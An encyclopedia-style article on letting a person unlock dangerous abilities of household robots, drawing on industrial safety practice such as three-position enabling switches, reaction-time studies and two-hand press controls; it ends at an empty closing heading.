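# Human-authorized unlocking of hazardous robot capabilities

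## What it means for a person to unlock a dangerous robot ability

Human-authorized unlocking is a safety arrangement that blocks certain robot abilities, such as handling a knife or pressing harder than the usual force limit, until a person deliberately makes them available. The idea is old in factories, where a technician who has to stand beside a moving robot arm holds down an enabling switch. It now matters in homes too, because companies have begun to sell household robots controlled by a learned model instead of a fixed program, and nobody can list in advance everything such a robot might do.

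Suppose an adult asks a household robot with two arms and humanlike hands to slice four carrots for dinner. The knives are in a block on the counter, and a five-year-old is somewhere in the house, probably upstairs. The robot may be quite capable of slicing the carrots, but whether it should use a knife depends on where the child will be over the next few minutes. The robot's cameras cannot show this, and the adult can only guess.

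### The model and the safety controller

A robot of this kind has two layers. The upper layer is the model, often a vision-language-action model, which is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in words into motion commands many times a second. A current example is NEO, a humanoid home robot from the California company 1X. According to 1X's product page, *NEO*, the robot uses a model named Redwood AI to learn and perform chores, and a built-in large language model to hold conversations.

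The lower layer is the safety controller, a separate, certified part of the robot that enforces limits whatever the model commands. Suppose the model commands the right hand to swing towards the knife block. The safety controller compares the arm's measured speed, force and position with bounds that engineers have stored in it, and slows the arm or cuts the power if any of them is out of bounds. These bounds are called safety-rated limits. They can restrict speed, force, region or tool, and the controller enforces them with a specified reliability. The model cannot change them. If it mistakes a thumb for a carrot, the robot can still act on that mistake, but it can't move faster or press harder than the limits allow.

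The controller can be this dependable because it handles only a few measured quantities, so engineers can test it thoroughly. For the same reason, it cannot recognise a child. A controller can verify that a coded tool is attached to a factory arm, but even a limit on tools is harder to enforce on a robot with humanlike hands, which can pick up any knife left on the counter.

Engineers grade the reliability of a safety function by its performance level (PL). The international standard ISO 13849-1 defines five levels, from a to e, by how rarely the function may fail dangerously, meaning that it would not work when someone needed it. At PL d, the average rate of dangerous failure must be below one in a million per hour (the band runs from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶). PL e is ten times stricter. At the worst rate PL d allows, a single robot running continuously would lose the protection about once every 114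 years. A fleet of 5,000 robots working four hours a day accumulates a million hours in 50 days, so at the same rate one of them would lose the protection about every seven weeks. An injury would also require someone to be in the way at that moment.

A performance level describes how reliably a limit holds, not whether the engineers chose the right limit. If they set a force limit too high, enforcing it at PL d still permits too much force. The model has no comparable figure. Its errors vary with the lighting, the wording of the request and the clutter on the counter, so an error rate measured in one kitchen may not hold in another.

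Standards for humanoids are unsettled. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards are adapting more slowly than the technology. The safety section of 1X's published specification for NEO lists a soft body, joints without pinch points, low-inertia drives and a score below 250 on the Head Injury Criterion, a crash-test measure of how violently a blow accelerates the head. The specification gives no performance level for any safety function.

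### Why fixed limits block useful work

Those four features all make the robot's own body gentle. Dar Sleeper, 1X's head of product and design, explained the reasoning in an interview with the podcaster John Koetsier. Koetsier's *Neo humanoid robot* records Sleeper contrasting a machine that weighs some 60 pounds (about 27 kilograms) and has little energy in its moving limbs with rivals that weigh 200 pounds. Low weight and low energy are a sound way to make a collision harmless, but they protect people much less when the robot's soft hand is holding something sharp.

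1X's *NEO’s Hands* (2026), the company's announcement of new hands for its robot, gives the peak force at a fingertip as 45 newtons, roughly the weight of a 4.6-kilogram object. Spread over a padded fingertip of one square centimetre, that force produces a pressure of 0.45 newtons per square millimetre, which feels like a firm prod. If the robot instead applies the same force through a knife whose edge is a hundredth of a millimetre wide and touches two centimetres of skin, the contact area is only 0.2 square millimetres. The pressure is then 225 newtons per square millimetre, 500 times as much and far more than skin withstands. Lowering the force limit would not prevent this, because a raw carrot resists a blade more than skin does, so any limit that lets the robot cut a carrot also lets it cut a child.

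A stuck jar lid raises the opposite problem: the object is blunt, but the job needs more force than a cautious limit allows. Suppose the lid is 8 centimetres across, so that its radius *r* is 0.04 metres, and that it takes a torque *T* of 6 newton-metres to break the seal. If the robot grips the lid from two sides and the coefficient of friction *μ* between fingers and metal is 0.5, each side has to press with a force of

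*F* = *T* / (2*μr*) = 6 / (2 × 0.5 × 0.04) = 150 newtons.

ISO/TS 15066, an industrial specification for robots that work alongside people, limits a steady squeeze on a worker's hand to 140 newtons. A robot held to that limit would not open this jar, even if it were strong enough. According to 1X, the wrist of its NEO robot delivers 17.75 newton-metres, almost three times the torque in the example.

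So if a manufacturer sets one permanent limit strict enough to keep a child safe at any hour, the robot can't do a good part of ordinary kitchen work. A limit loose enough to allow that work is unsafe whenever the child walks in.

### Exclusion, autonomous relaxation and unlocking

A manufacturer can leave the dangerous ability out, as 1X did when it opened orders for NEO in October 2025. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that, according to 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, the robot cannot pick up things that are hot, sharp or overly heavy. Nobody in the household has to decide whether to unlock the ability, so nobody can make that decision wrongly, but an adult still has to do tasks such as slicing carrots.

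A robot may be unable to use a knife because something blocks it or because nobody has trained it to. If it only lacks training, a software update can add the ability. In January, 1X (2026) announced a model that it says lets NEO "turn any request into an AI capability on demand", including with objects it has never encountered. Sleeper also told Koetsier (*Neo's amazing new hands*) that NEO would ship with more hardware capability than its AI could yet use, and Koetsier expects regular over-the-air updates to close the gap. Missing skills are temporary on such a robot, so a lasting exclusion needs a block outside the model.

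In autonomous relaxation, the alternative to human authorization, the model loosens the limit itself when it classifies the situation as safe. The limits exist to contain the model's errors, but the same model controls when they apply. If a kitchen robot's model fails to detect a child in the doorway, the robot will keep cutting and the model will keep classifying the kitchen as safe. That one error defeats two protections that were supposed to be independent, and models do miss physical hazards that a person would notice. Autonomous relaxation does have advantages, because the robot is at the cutting board with its cameras running for the whole job, can stop an arm faster than a person can reach for a phone, and doesn't interrupt anyone with questions.

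An unlock puts a person at that point instead. It is a human act that makes a normally blocked ability available within a stated scope, which specifies the tool, task, region, force and duration. For the carrots, the scope might be the small knife, slicing only, the space directly above the chopping board, enough force for a root vegetable, and ten minutes. The unlock replaces one set of safety-rated limits with another, and the safety controller enforces the new set as strictly as the old.

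A person unlocks a dangerous ability only if their act reaches the safety controller by a route that the model cannot imitate. Telling the robot "go ahead, it's fine" does not qualify if the model interprets the sentence and then reports to the controller that permission exists. That would still be autonomous relaxation, and even a young child could say the sentence. A physical key or a button wired to the controller meets the requirement more clearly.

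The adult mostly contributes knowledge of things outside the camera's view, such as that the child has a friend over or went to the park an hour ago. Unlike the model, the adult also has a stake in the outcome. But people can be distracted, mistaken or in another room, and how useful the arrangement is depends on how often they refuse permission when they should.

### Holding a control, approving an action, changing a setting

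"A person gave permission" can describe three quite different acts, and they go stale at different speeds.

The most demanding way to unlock an ability is to hold a control for as long as the hazardous motion lasts. The adult stands in the kitchen holding a switch, and the knife can move only while the switch is pressed. The main strength of this method is that permission ends when the adult lets go, so releasing the switch is enough to stop the knife if the child appears. But an adult who has to stand there for five minutes while the robot slices carrots gains little over slicing them by hand. The method is much more practical for opening a jar, which takes three seconds.

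Approving a single action takes less time. The robot presents a request specifying the knife, the board and the duration, and the adult approves it once and can then leave the room. However, the information behind that approval can quickly go out of date. A child running at two metres per second crosses a four-metre kitchen in two seconds, while the approval may be four minutes old. This kind of permission therefore needs a reliable way to revoke it, even while the robot is moving, and a person or system to notice when circumstances have changed.

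A standing setting is the loosest kind of unlock. An adult turns on "sharp tools" in an app, and the ability stays available until somebody turns it off. The adult decides without a particular task or child in mind, so the setting may suit a household of two adults for months and then be wrong on the afternoon a young niece visits. It also covers requests from people who had no part in the decision. Its advantage is that it doesn't interrupt anyone, which matters because people tend to stop reading prompts that keep recurring.

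A manufacturer can combine a standing setting with approval for each use. A household might have to turn on the setting before the robot will consider any request involving a knife, then approve knife use again for each meal. Even with both, a setting turned on in March can't reflect who is in the kitchen in June.

### What home robots offered by late 2026

The closest thing to an unlock on a home robot now for sale is the option to have a remote human operator guide it, rather than permission to use a hazardous tool such as a blade. 1X describes NEO as autonomous by default and invites owners to schedule an "Expert" from the company to guide the robot through any chore it does not know. When the robot launched, Merritt (2025), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, reported that NEO performed none of the tasks in a *Wall Street Journal* reporter's test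 autonomously, and that complicated chores would require a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset.

Owners control this access through an app. The Jerusalem Post reported that owners decide when an operator may take over and for which tasks, and can set zones the robot may not enter. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* adds that remote operation happens only on request, that the owner can end a session at any time, and that the robot's ears light up blue while an operator has permission to control it. The light can alert people in the house who never agreed to remote operation.

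The scheme mixes the three kinds of permission. Booking an operator for Tuesday's laundry approves one action. Ynetnews' *NEO* also describes owners setting time windows when operators may take control, and a window that recurs every weekday would be a standing setting, like the forbidden zones. Ending a session early is revocation. A dangerous ability should work the same way, blocked by default and unlocked by the owner for a limited time and task. However, this scheme is mainly meant to protect privacy, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether a safety controller or ordinary software enforces the block.

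In July 2026, 1X announced hands that it says can use a screwdriver and pour tea from a kettle, tasks that seem to conflict with its launch rule against sharp and hot things. In the announcement, 1X refers to "virtually any task a human can do with their hands", but it does not mention a knife or describe a setting that would let an owner permit one. Koetsier, reacting the same day, imagined the robot cutting up tomatoes and carrots for a salad, but that was his own extrapolation.

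Autonomy advanced less visibly. The Next Web's *Home robots already walk* (2026) praised the new hands but called the chores and the autonomy "another matter". In late October, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, still described a $20,000 robot working under an operator in a headset. OODA Loop's *1X NEO* says 1X aims to reach its first private customers in the United States by the end of 2026. While an operator is moving the arms, a person watches each motion through the robot's cameras, but that person is a company employee who has no more information than the robot about whether the child has come downstairs.

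No home robot maker appears to have announced a setting that lets the owner allow the robot to use a knife. An adult who wants a robot to chop four carrots can buy one that doesn't use knives, and can let a stranger operate it by appointment, but cannot allow the robot itself to use a knife for ten minutes.

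## Three-position enabling devices

A technician teaching a robot arm a new weld may have to stand within its reach while it moves, close enough to see where the tool touches the metal. According to DGUV, the association of Germany's statutory accident insurers, technicians must do some of this setup work inside the safety fence, so every industrial robot has operating modes for when people are inside.

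In those modes, the technician holds an enabling device. Hazardous motion is possible only while someone holds it, but holding it does not start the motion. The device is usually a three-position switch on the teach pendant, the hand-held unit used to steer and program the arm.

### How the switch works

Epson's *Enable Switch*, a page from the company's robot manual, names the three positions home, enabling and panic. In the home position nobody is pressing the switch, its electrical contacts are open and the arm cannot move. A light squeeze moves the switch to the enabling position and closes the contacts, and a hard squeeze pushes it further to the panic position and opens them again.

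The contacts stay open on the way back from a hard squeeze, as IDEC's *What is a 3-position enabling switch?* explains. (IDEC manufactures these switches.) Otherwise a technician who clenched in fright and then relaxed would pass through the middle position and set the arm moving again. At half depth, therefore, the contacts can be either closed or open, depending on where the fingers came from:

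| Starting point | What the hand does | Contacts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Released | Squeezes lightly | Closed: motion possible |
| Half-pressed, contacts closed | Lets go | Open |
| Half-pressed, contacts closed | Clenches | Open |
| Fully squeezed | Relaxes to half depth | Still open |
| Half depth after a clench | Lets go completely | Open, ready for a new light squeeze |

Two springs help the technician feel where the middle position is. A light spring returns the switch to off when the hand lets go, and a much stronger spring beyond the middle position gives way only to a hard squeeze. Fryman (2002), in *New Thinking in Machinery Safeguarding Strategy*, described this arrangement as the one that had worked best up to then.

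The International Electrotechnical Commission's switch standard (IEC, 2020) describes a signal that allows a separate start control to begin motion, so closing the contacts doesn't by itself move the arm. When the signal ends, the machine stops and nobody can start it. On ABB robots, if the motors cut out for any reason while the technician is gripping the switch, the technician has to let go before the motors will come on again.

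### Why two positions were not enough

The older "dead-man" switch has two positions, on when pressed and off when released. It protects a technician who drops the pendant, faints or jumps back, but it relies on a frightened person letting go. Fryman, who directed standards development at the US trade body for robotics, wrote that many people hold tighter, in what he called a death grip. On a two-position switch, a tighter grip keeps the robot moving towards the person who is trying to stop it. IDEC describes both reactions as reflexes and says that nobody can predict which one a startled person will have.

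There is little published evidence for this. Fryman refers to "studies and anecdotal information" without giving figures, and a note in the American robot standard says only that tests have shown both reactions. The three-position design doesn't depend on which reaction is more common, because it stops the robot in either case. It does not help someone who freezes with their grip unchanged or doesn't notice the danger. Epson warns that the switch protects people only if the operator notices the danger and reacts properly.

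The American standard ANSI/RIA R15.06-1999 required three-position enabling devices on teach pendants. In 2006 the IEC published a standard for the switch itself, IEC 60947-5-8, and in 2020 revised it to reflect a growing range of uses and to add a procedure for determining a switch's reliability. The international robot standard, ISO 10218, also covers three-position devices. A draft of its 2011 edition, listed by the British standards body BSI, has an annex on how the device should function.

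### What the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 requires

The current edition divides industrial robots into two classes. A Class I robot has a moving mass of at most 10 kilograms, a maximum force of 50 newtons and a top speed of 250 millimetres per second. A robot that exceeds any of these limits is Class II. Shida (2026), in *What evolving robot standards mean for implementations of cobots*, reports that a Class II teach pendant must have a three-position device, while the manufacturer of a Class I robot may omit it if a risk assessment shows that other measures reduce the risk enough. Shida, whose employer IDEC has an obvious interest in the advice, adds that the device is probably still the best way to comply when a technician uses a pendant to start a Class I robot's motion.

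An exemption existed before 2025, but few robots could use it. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) explains that a manufacturer could omit the enabling switch on a robot designed to work beside people if fixed safety limits made every task, including repair and programming, as safe as the switch would. The limits also had to be impossible to change in a way that created a hazard. But users of nearly all such robots have to adjust the limits when they install the robot or give it a new job, and DGUV says they must use an enabling switch to do so. By that reasoning, a person needs the switch to loosen a robot's limits even if the robot's everyday work does not require it.

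The exemption for Class I robots would be a poor guide for robots that handle kitchen knives, since a blade can cut skin at well under 50 newtons. At a safety conference in 2016, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asked whether a weak or force-limited robot that handles a knife is an acceptable collaborative application, according to Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*. The class describes the robot without its tool, and the standard makes whoever designs the application responsible for the tool's hazards.

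None of this binds the maker of a household robot. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) excludes consumer products and assumes workplaces that admit only working adults. For industrial robots, however, the European Union listed the new edition as a harmonised standard on 7 September 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. Regulators there therefore presume that a manufacturer who follows it meets the legal safety requirements it covers. ANSI reports that the United States adopted its counterpart, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, in October 2025.

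### How quickly people stop a robot

It takes time for a person to see a reason to stop a robot arm and then use a switch to do it. In the 1980s researchers began to measure that delay, mostly in Japan and in work for the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, counted ten robot-related deaths in Japan by the end of 1987 and two in the United States. People were most at risk when they programmed or repaired robots. *Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* (1987) reports that in 27 of 36 robot injuries in Sweden, the injured person had been adjusting, repairing or programming.

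*Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor* (Etherton, 1987) splits the time needed to stop a robot into five parts: the person perceives the motion, decides to act and moves a hand, then the controller responds and the brakes stop the arm. An enabling switch shortens the hand movement because the person's fingers are already on it.

Collins measured how much time this could save. Twelve men aged 21 to 30 watched an industrial robot repeat a task. When it made an erratic movement, they lifted their fingers from a touch pad and pressed an emergency-stop button on a mock pendant. Collins tested two button sizes in ten locations, with three trials of each combination. After leaving the pad, the hand took an average of 0.11 to 0.17 seconds to reach and press the button, depending on its size and location. An arm moving at 250 millimetres per second travels 28 to 42 millimetres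 in that time.

The experiment closest to an enabling switch is one that Sugimoto and colleagues carried out in Japan in 1984. Helander and Karwan (1987), in *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations*, give an account of it. Eleven people, mostly students, pressed a pendant button that should have made a robot rise. It came towards them instead, as if they had pressed the wrong button, and they had to release the button to stop it. They took 0.53 seconds on average. (A shorter paper with the same lead author says that they pushed a stop button, which would make the comparison with an enabling switch less close.)

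The Japanese researchers then allowed for slow reactions by adding two standard deviations to the average, which gave 1.42 seconds. At 14 centimetres per second, an arm moves just under 20 centimetres in that time. A technician's face might be 20 to 30 centimetres from the robot during teaching, so they concluded that 14 centimetres per second would let virtually any operator stop the arm before it struck. The actual margin is smaller because the calculation leaves out braking. If the arm takes another 0.2 seconds to slow evenly to a stop, it travels over 21 centimetres. The standard deviation, about 0.45 seconds, is also nearly as large as the average, which suggests that a few people reacted very slowly. Eleven participants are too few to show how slow the slowest technicians would be.

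Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, found quicker reactions in their own pilot experiment. In each trial, a robot arm travelled back and forth 20 to 30 times and went past its target three times at random. Nine men aged 20 to 60 watched the arm and hit a palm button when it overran. At 15 centimetres per second the arm overran by 6 centimetres on average, which corresponds to a reaction time of about 0.4 seconds. At 45 centimetres per second the overrun was 10.9 centimetres and the reaction time only about 0.25 seconds. Tripling the speed less than doubled the overrun because people noticed a fast overrun sooner.

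Those men knew what to look for and saw it several times in every trial. The overrun is longer in less favourable conditions. In *A study of human performance*, Beauchamp (1989) tested five students and four industrial workers. The arm travelled further before they stopped it when they had a more demanding task, when the light was as dim as 10 lux, and when the motion began at the edge of their vision. An adult who holds a switch while helping a child with homework meets at least two of those conditions.

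People are also poor judges of how much room they need. Helander and Karwan describe a test by the Japanese researcher Nagamachi in which participants stood as close to an approaching arm as they thought safe. The median distance was 1.3 centimetres at the lowest speed (14 centimetres per second) and 19.5 centimetres at the highest (46 centimetres per second). During the average reaction time from Sugimoto's experiment, the arm would have travelled about 7 centimetres at the lowest speed and 24 centimetres at the highest, so the typical participant stood too close at both speeds.

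### The controls around the switch

Since reactions vary so much, the standards require other protections besides the switch. Manufacturers duplicate the contacts, so that if one welds shut the other can still stop the robot. The safety controller compares the two contacts and blocks a restart if their states don't match. The contacts never open or close at exactly the same instant, so Universal Robots' *Three Position Enabling Device* specifies a tolerance of one second for that company's robots. IDEC says that a system with an enabling switch on an industrial robot normally has to meet PL d and Category 3, which means that no single fault disables the protection. IBF Solutions also lists PL d as the default for the enabling function in the 2025 standard, though a designer may justify another level with a fuller risk assessment.

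The technician also has to select an operating mode. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* describes a selector that locks in each position, such as a key switch, or an access code that serves the same purpose. In automatic mode, the robot runs its program while people stay outside the fence. In manual reduced-speed mode, a person may be inside with the enabling device, and the arm may move no faster than 250 millimetres per second. The robot's safety functions enforce this limit, also at PL d by default.

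The figure of 250 millimetres per second has a weaker basis than its wide use suggests. Helander and Karwan called it "clearly arbitrary" when it entered the American and international standards, and said committee members acknowledged this. At that speed, an arm moves 35 centimetres in the 1.42 seconds that Sugimoto's team allowed for a slow reaction, which is more than the distance between a technician's face and the robot. Beauchamp recommended 170 millimetres per second for work near a robot that has no dead-man switch.

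Anyone else inside the fence needs protection too. Epson allows only the person holding the switch to enter the dangerous area. A German training presentation from Robotics Consulting, which nicknames the device the "it's my own fault" button, calls for one switch for each person in the guarded space.

### Unlocking a faster mode

Some faults appear only at full speed, so manual high-speed mode lets a technician inside the fence watch the arm run faster than 250 millimetres per second. Among established controls on industrial robots, this mode is probably the closest to the unlock a kitchen robot would need, because a person deliberately replaces one enforced limit with a looser one for a short time.

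Universal Robots' *Three Position* describes how a technician allows the robot to move faster in manual mode. The technician opens a settings screen, taps "Unlock", enters the safety password, switches on "Allow manual high speed" and applies the change. The arm's tool and elbow may then exceed 250 millimetres per second, but that limit returns if nobody touches the enabling device for five minutes. The option is available only when the robot is in manual mode and has a three-position enabling device.

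This procedure combines two permissions that last for different lengths of time. The password raises the speed limit for a period, and the switch permits motion only while the technician grips it. A technician who lets go and walks away stops the arm at once, and the higher limit expires a few minutes later even if they forget about it. However, the five-minute rule depends on whether the switch is used, not on who uses it. A colleague who picks up the pendant after four minutes could still run the arm at high speed without entering the password.

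Other manufacturers add a further control. *Emergency stops*, from an ABB robot manual, requires a hold-to-run control for manual operation at full speed, so the arm moves only while the technician presses it. *Safe Working Procedures*, a section of another robot manual, reserves full speed for trained staff who know the risks. Household users lack that training, so a manufacturer that used this mode for a kitchen robot would have to make the unlocked limits safe for someone who has never read the manual.

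### Stopping distance and a knife

A short calculation shows how much the speed limit contributes. Assume that the person takes 0.5 seconds to react and that the arm then brakes evenly for 0.2 seconds. During the reaction the tool moves at its full speed *v*, and while braking it averages half that speed, so the stopping distance is

*d* = *v* × 0.5 + ½ × *v* × 0.2 = 0.6*v*.

At 250 millimetres per second the tool travels 0.15 metres before it stops, and at 1 metre per second it travels 0.6 metres. With the slow reaction of 1.42 seconds from the Japanese experiment and the same braking, the distances become 0.38 and 1.52 metres. Real braking times vary with speed, load and arm extension, as Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance When Safeguard is Open* shows, so an engineer would use measured values for the particular robot.

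A robot slicing a carrot might lower its knife 4 centimetres, which takes 0.16 seconds at 250 millimetres per second. The quickest average reaction in the experiments was about 0.25 seconds, so if somebody's finger is under the blade when the stroke begins, the person holding the switch cannot react in time to prevent the cut, only to stop the robot before the next stroke. Under the assumed times, the blade could move at no more than about 83 millimetres per second for the switch to protect a hand 5 centimetres away.

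The switch is more useful against a danger that develops over a second or two, such as a child running in. A child moving at 2 metres per second covers 1.4 metres in the 0.7 seconds between the adult seeing them and the arm stopping. A blade moving towards the child at 250 millimetres per second adds another 0.15 metres. The adult therefore has to see the child at least 1.55 metres from the knife, which is possible in most kitchens if the adult is watching the door. With the slow reaction, the distance rises to about 3.6 metres, nearly the full length of a four-metre kitchen. Even if the robot stops as intended, a child who keeps running can still hit the knife and be cut.

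### Holding the switch at home

In a factory, using the enabling device takes the technician almost no extra time, because they have to be there to teach the robot anyway. At home, an adult has to stay and hold the device while the robot does a chore it was meant to take over.

The adult holding the switch would also know less than the factory technician about what the robot will do next. The technician generally starts each movement from the pendant that holds the switch, so an unexpected movement stands out. A model-driven robot chooses its own movements, so the adult has to judge from the motion alone whether a sideways sweep of the knife is a mistake or the robot's way of clearing the board.

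The reflexes that a three-position device relies on may not protect a child either. People let go or clench when they are startled, usually because the machine is coming at them. When the robot threatens a child on the other side of the counter, the adult holding the device may have no such reflex and has to notice the danger and decide to act. Factories give a separate switch to everyone within reach of the robot, but that does not work for a five-year-old, and a kitchen has no fence to keep out people without a switch.

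The device could suit very short jobs, such as opening a jar. It could also suit someone with arthritis who can't safely control a knife but can sit beside the robot, keep a lightly sprung switch half-pressed, and quickly release or squeeze it. The robot could fetch, wash and clear up on its own and require the switch only while it is holding the blade. This would shorten the time an adult has to stay, but they still couldn't leave the kitchen while the robot cuts.

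## Two-hand controls and the bypassing of safety devices

A two-hand control has two buttons, and the machine makes its dangerous movement only while a person presses both. This occupies both hands, whereas an enabling switch leaves one free to reach under the blade. Factories use two-hand controls mainly on power presses, which shape or cut metal by driving a ram down onto a die where the operator has just placed a part. Holding the buttons keeps the operator's hands out of the die.

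Two electrical contacts are therefore enough to show where the operator's hands are, without a camera or a model. The protection also doesn't depend on how quickly the operator notices danger. A hand has to leave its button before it can reach the die, and the machine begins to stop as soon as the button is released.

### The rules in ISO 13851

The international standard for these controls is ISO 13851 (*Safety of machinery*, 2019). It requires the operator to use both hands to start the movement and keep it going. Releasing either button ends the signal that permits the movement. On all but the simplest type, the operator then has to release both buttons before the signal can return. If the left button of a press jams in the pressed position, this rule keeps the press from starting again until somebody frees the button. Otherwise, the operator could start the next stroke with the right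 hand while the left hand was in the die.

The standard counts two button presses as simultaneous if they overlap, even if the second begins four seconds after the first. Type III, the strictest type, also requires the second press to come within 0.5 seconds of the first. If it comes later, nothing moves, and the operator has to release both buttons and begin again. The time limit prevents a start when one button was already down before the operator touched the other.

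| Requirement | I | II | IIIA | IIIB | IIIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hands needed, and releasing either ends the signal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protection against accidental use and bypassing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both buttons released before a restart | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second press within 0.5 seconds | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reliability | PL c or better | PL d or better, Category 3 | PL c or better | PL d or better, Category 3 | PL e, Category 4 |

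The letters after type III concern only reliability. A type IIIA control has stricter rules than a type II control for how the operator must press the buttons, but its circuit may fail more often. The standard leaves the choice of type to a risk assessment of the particular machine.

Some older presses use a two-hand trip instead. The operator presses both buttons to start the stroke, and the ram then completes it even if the operator lets go. This is closer to approving a single action than to holding a control, and it is safe only if the ram finishes before a hand can reach it. A press stroke may be short enough, but a kitchen robot might slice carrots for five minutes, so checking the buttons only at the start would give the adult's hands almost no protection.

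### How far away the buttons must be

A hand can still reach the die too soon if the buttons are too close. ISSA's *Two-hand controls* (2020), a leaflet from the International Social Security Association's section on machine safety, gives the minimum distance for presses as

*S* = *K* × *T* + *C*.

*S* is the distance in millimetres between the danger area and the control. *K* is an assumed hand speed of 1,600 millimetres per second, and *T* is the time from the release of a button to the end of the dangerous movement. *C* allows for fingers stretching towards the danger before the operator releases the button. The leaflet sets *C* at 250 millimetres or more for open buttons and allows zero for buttons under a suitable cover.

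*T* includes the controller's response, the time the machine takes to stop and a tolerance. An engineer who measures it uses the highest of ten results, according to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a manufacturer of safety equipment. If *T* is 0.3 seconds and the buttons are open,

*S* = 1,600 × 0.3 + 250 = 730 millimetres.

With covered buttons the distance falls to 480 millimetres.

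This example uses the older value of *C*. The current distance standard, ISO 13855, published as ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), has separate clauses for two-hand controls that prevent the hand from encroaching in this way and for those that do not. Pilz reports that the new edition changed the formula for two-hand controls. The general formula now replaces *C* with two allowances, one for reach and one for uncertainties such as measurement error and weakening brakes. The calculation starts with a hand speed of 2,000 millimetres per second. If the resulting distance is more than 500 millimetres, the designer may recalculate it with a speed of 1,600, but the new distance may not be less than 500 millimetres.

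With both allowances at zero, that general formula first gives a distance of 2,000 × 0.3 = 600 millimetres for covered buttons. The designer can recalculate with the lower speed, which gives 480 millimetres, but has to round up to 500. The distance for open buttons is still 730 millimetres if the reach allowance remains 250 and the other is zero. A manufacturer would have to take the actual allowances from the clause on two-hand controls.

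Machine Design's *inadequate punch press safety measures cost operator her fingers* describes an injury on a press that had been converted from a foot pedal to two palm buttons. Inspectors found that the buttons needed to be 115 inches (2.9 metres) from the closing plates but were only 15 inches (38 centimetres) away. A hand moving at 1.6 metres per second covers that shorter distance in less than a quarter of a second. An operator cannot feed parts by hand from 2.9 metres away, so a press that slow to stop needs a different kind of protection.

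### Reaching in before the press stops

Operators sometimes start a stroke, see that the part is crooked and reach in to straighten it while the ram is coming down. Researchers call this an after-reach and think it is instinctive. *Investigation of the after-reach hazard in two-hand controlled power press operations* (Pizatella, Etherton and colleagues, 1983) simulated it on a model press with the buttons in two locations. The US institute NIOSH later ran a larger experiment.

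*Safe Distance for Machinery Actuators* (Jensen and Stobbe, 2016) describes that experiment. Sixty machine operators, nearly all of whom used a press at work, fed parts into a simulated press at a steady rhythm. At random moments the apparatus knocked the part out of place, and the operators quickly reached in to correct it, as instructed. The formula did not always protect 40% of the operators, because they could reach faster than 1.6 metres per second.

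The result looks less alarming if one counts reaches instead of people. The NIOSH researchers had kept only each operator's fastest reach out of four. Jensen, in *Two-Hand Actuator Placement for Power Press Operation*, analysed all 240 reaches from each of the two button positions. Half of those from the upper buttons were slower than 0.91 metres per second, and only a little over one in ten exceeded 1.6. The formula allows for 48 centimetres of hand movement in 0.3 seconds, but 5% of these reaches were faster than 2.14 metres per second, which would carry a hand 64 centimetres in that time. The fastest reach of all, from the lower buttons, was 3.63 metres per second, or 1.09 metres in the same time. The extra 25 centimetres for open buttons is meant for fingers that have a head start, so a designer can't count on it to protect fast hands.

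Jensen suggests that standards bodies could choose a speed that covers a stated percentage of reaches, since nobody knows how often operators make them. Jensen compares this with rules on fall protection, which apply only above a certain height even though some people die in shorter falls. The proposal's weakness is that fast reaches are not spread evenly over the workforce. Ten of the twelve men aged 20 to 30 in the NIOSH experiment exceeded 1.6 metres per second when reaching from the upper buttons. A standard that covers 90% of all reaches could leave the same young men unprotected whenever they reach in. NIOSH had separately found that young male operators were apparently at greater risk of press injuries.

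According to Jensen, the figure of 1.6 metres per second comes from a small study of students in the 1930s, so its basis is weak, like that of the speed limit for robots in manual mode. ISO defends the approach speeds in its standard as "time tested and proven in practical experience". The NIOSH researchers concluded that protecting every operator would require assuming a speed of 3.0 metres per second. In the example above, that would move open buttons from 73 centimetres to 1.15 metres from the die. Jensen objects that operators would have to lean forward on every cycle, and that some people with shorter arms could not reach the die at all.

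Moving the buttons back also gains less time than the formula implies. In Jensen and Stobbe's own experiment, nine male engineering students moved their hands faster when the buttons were further away, probably because the hand spent more time at full speed. On the line they fitted for the upper buttons, increasing the distance from 40 to 60 centimetres raises the average speed from 1.37 to 1.93 metres per second. The reach then takes only about 0.02 seconds longer, whereas a constant 1.6 metres per second would add 0.125 seconds. The effect was weaker in the two lower positions, and nine students are too few to base a standard on. But the direction of the result suggests that a designer gains more by making the brake faster than by moving the buttons back.

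### Protection for one person only

ISO defines a two-hand control as a protective measure only for the person who operates it. Even a perfectly placed control does not protect anyone else, and this limit matters more in a home than in a factory. If a colleague leans in from the side, the ram will come down on the colleague's hand while the operator's hands are safely on the buttons.

When several people operate a press, each needs a separate pair of buttons. According to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's *Machine Guarding eTool*, every pair must be engaged for the press to complete a stroke, and the ram stops if anyone takes a hand off any button. Each operator must press both buttons within 0.5 seconds of each other, but the operators don't have to press in unison.

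This protects people whom the employer has assigned to the press, but not a passer-by, who has no buttons. In Germany, DGUV's guidance on used presses requires protection for every operator and, during setup, for every side from which someone could reach in. *New EU-Type Examination Norm* (2022), a notice from the press manufacturer Schmidt Technology, announced that the company's two-hand presses would get extra guarding to stop anyone other than the operator from accidentally reaching the work area. The company was responding to a new series of safety standards for presses, and it added a physical barrier because no arrangement of the operator's buttons could protect a second person.

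### A two-hand control in the kitchen

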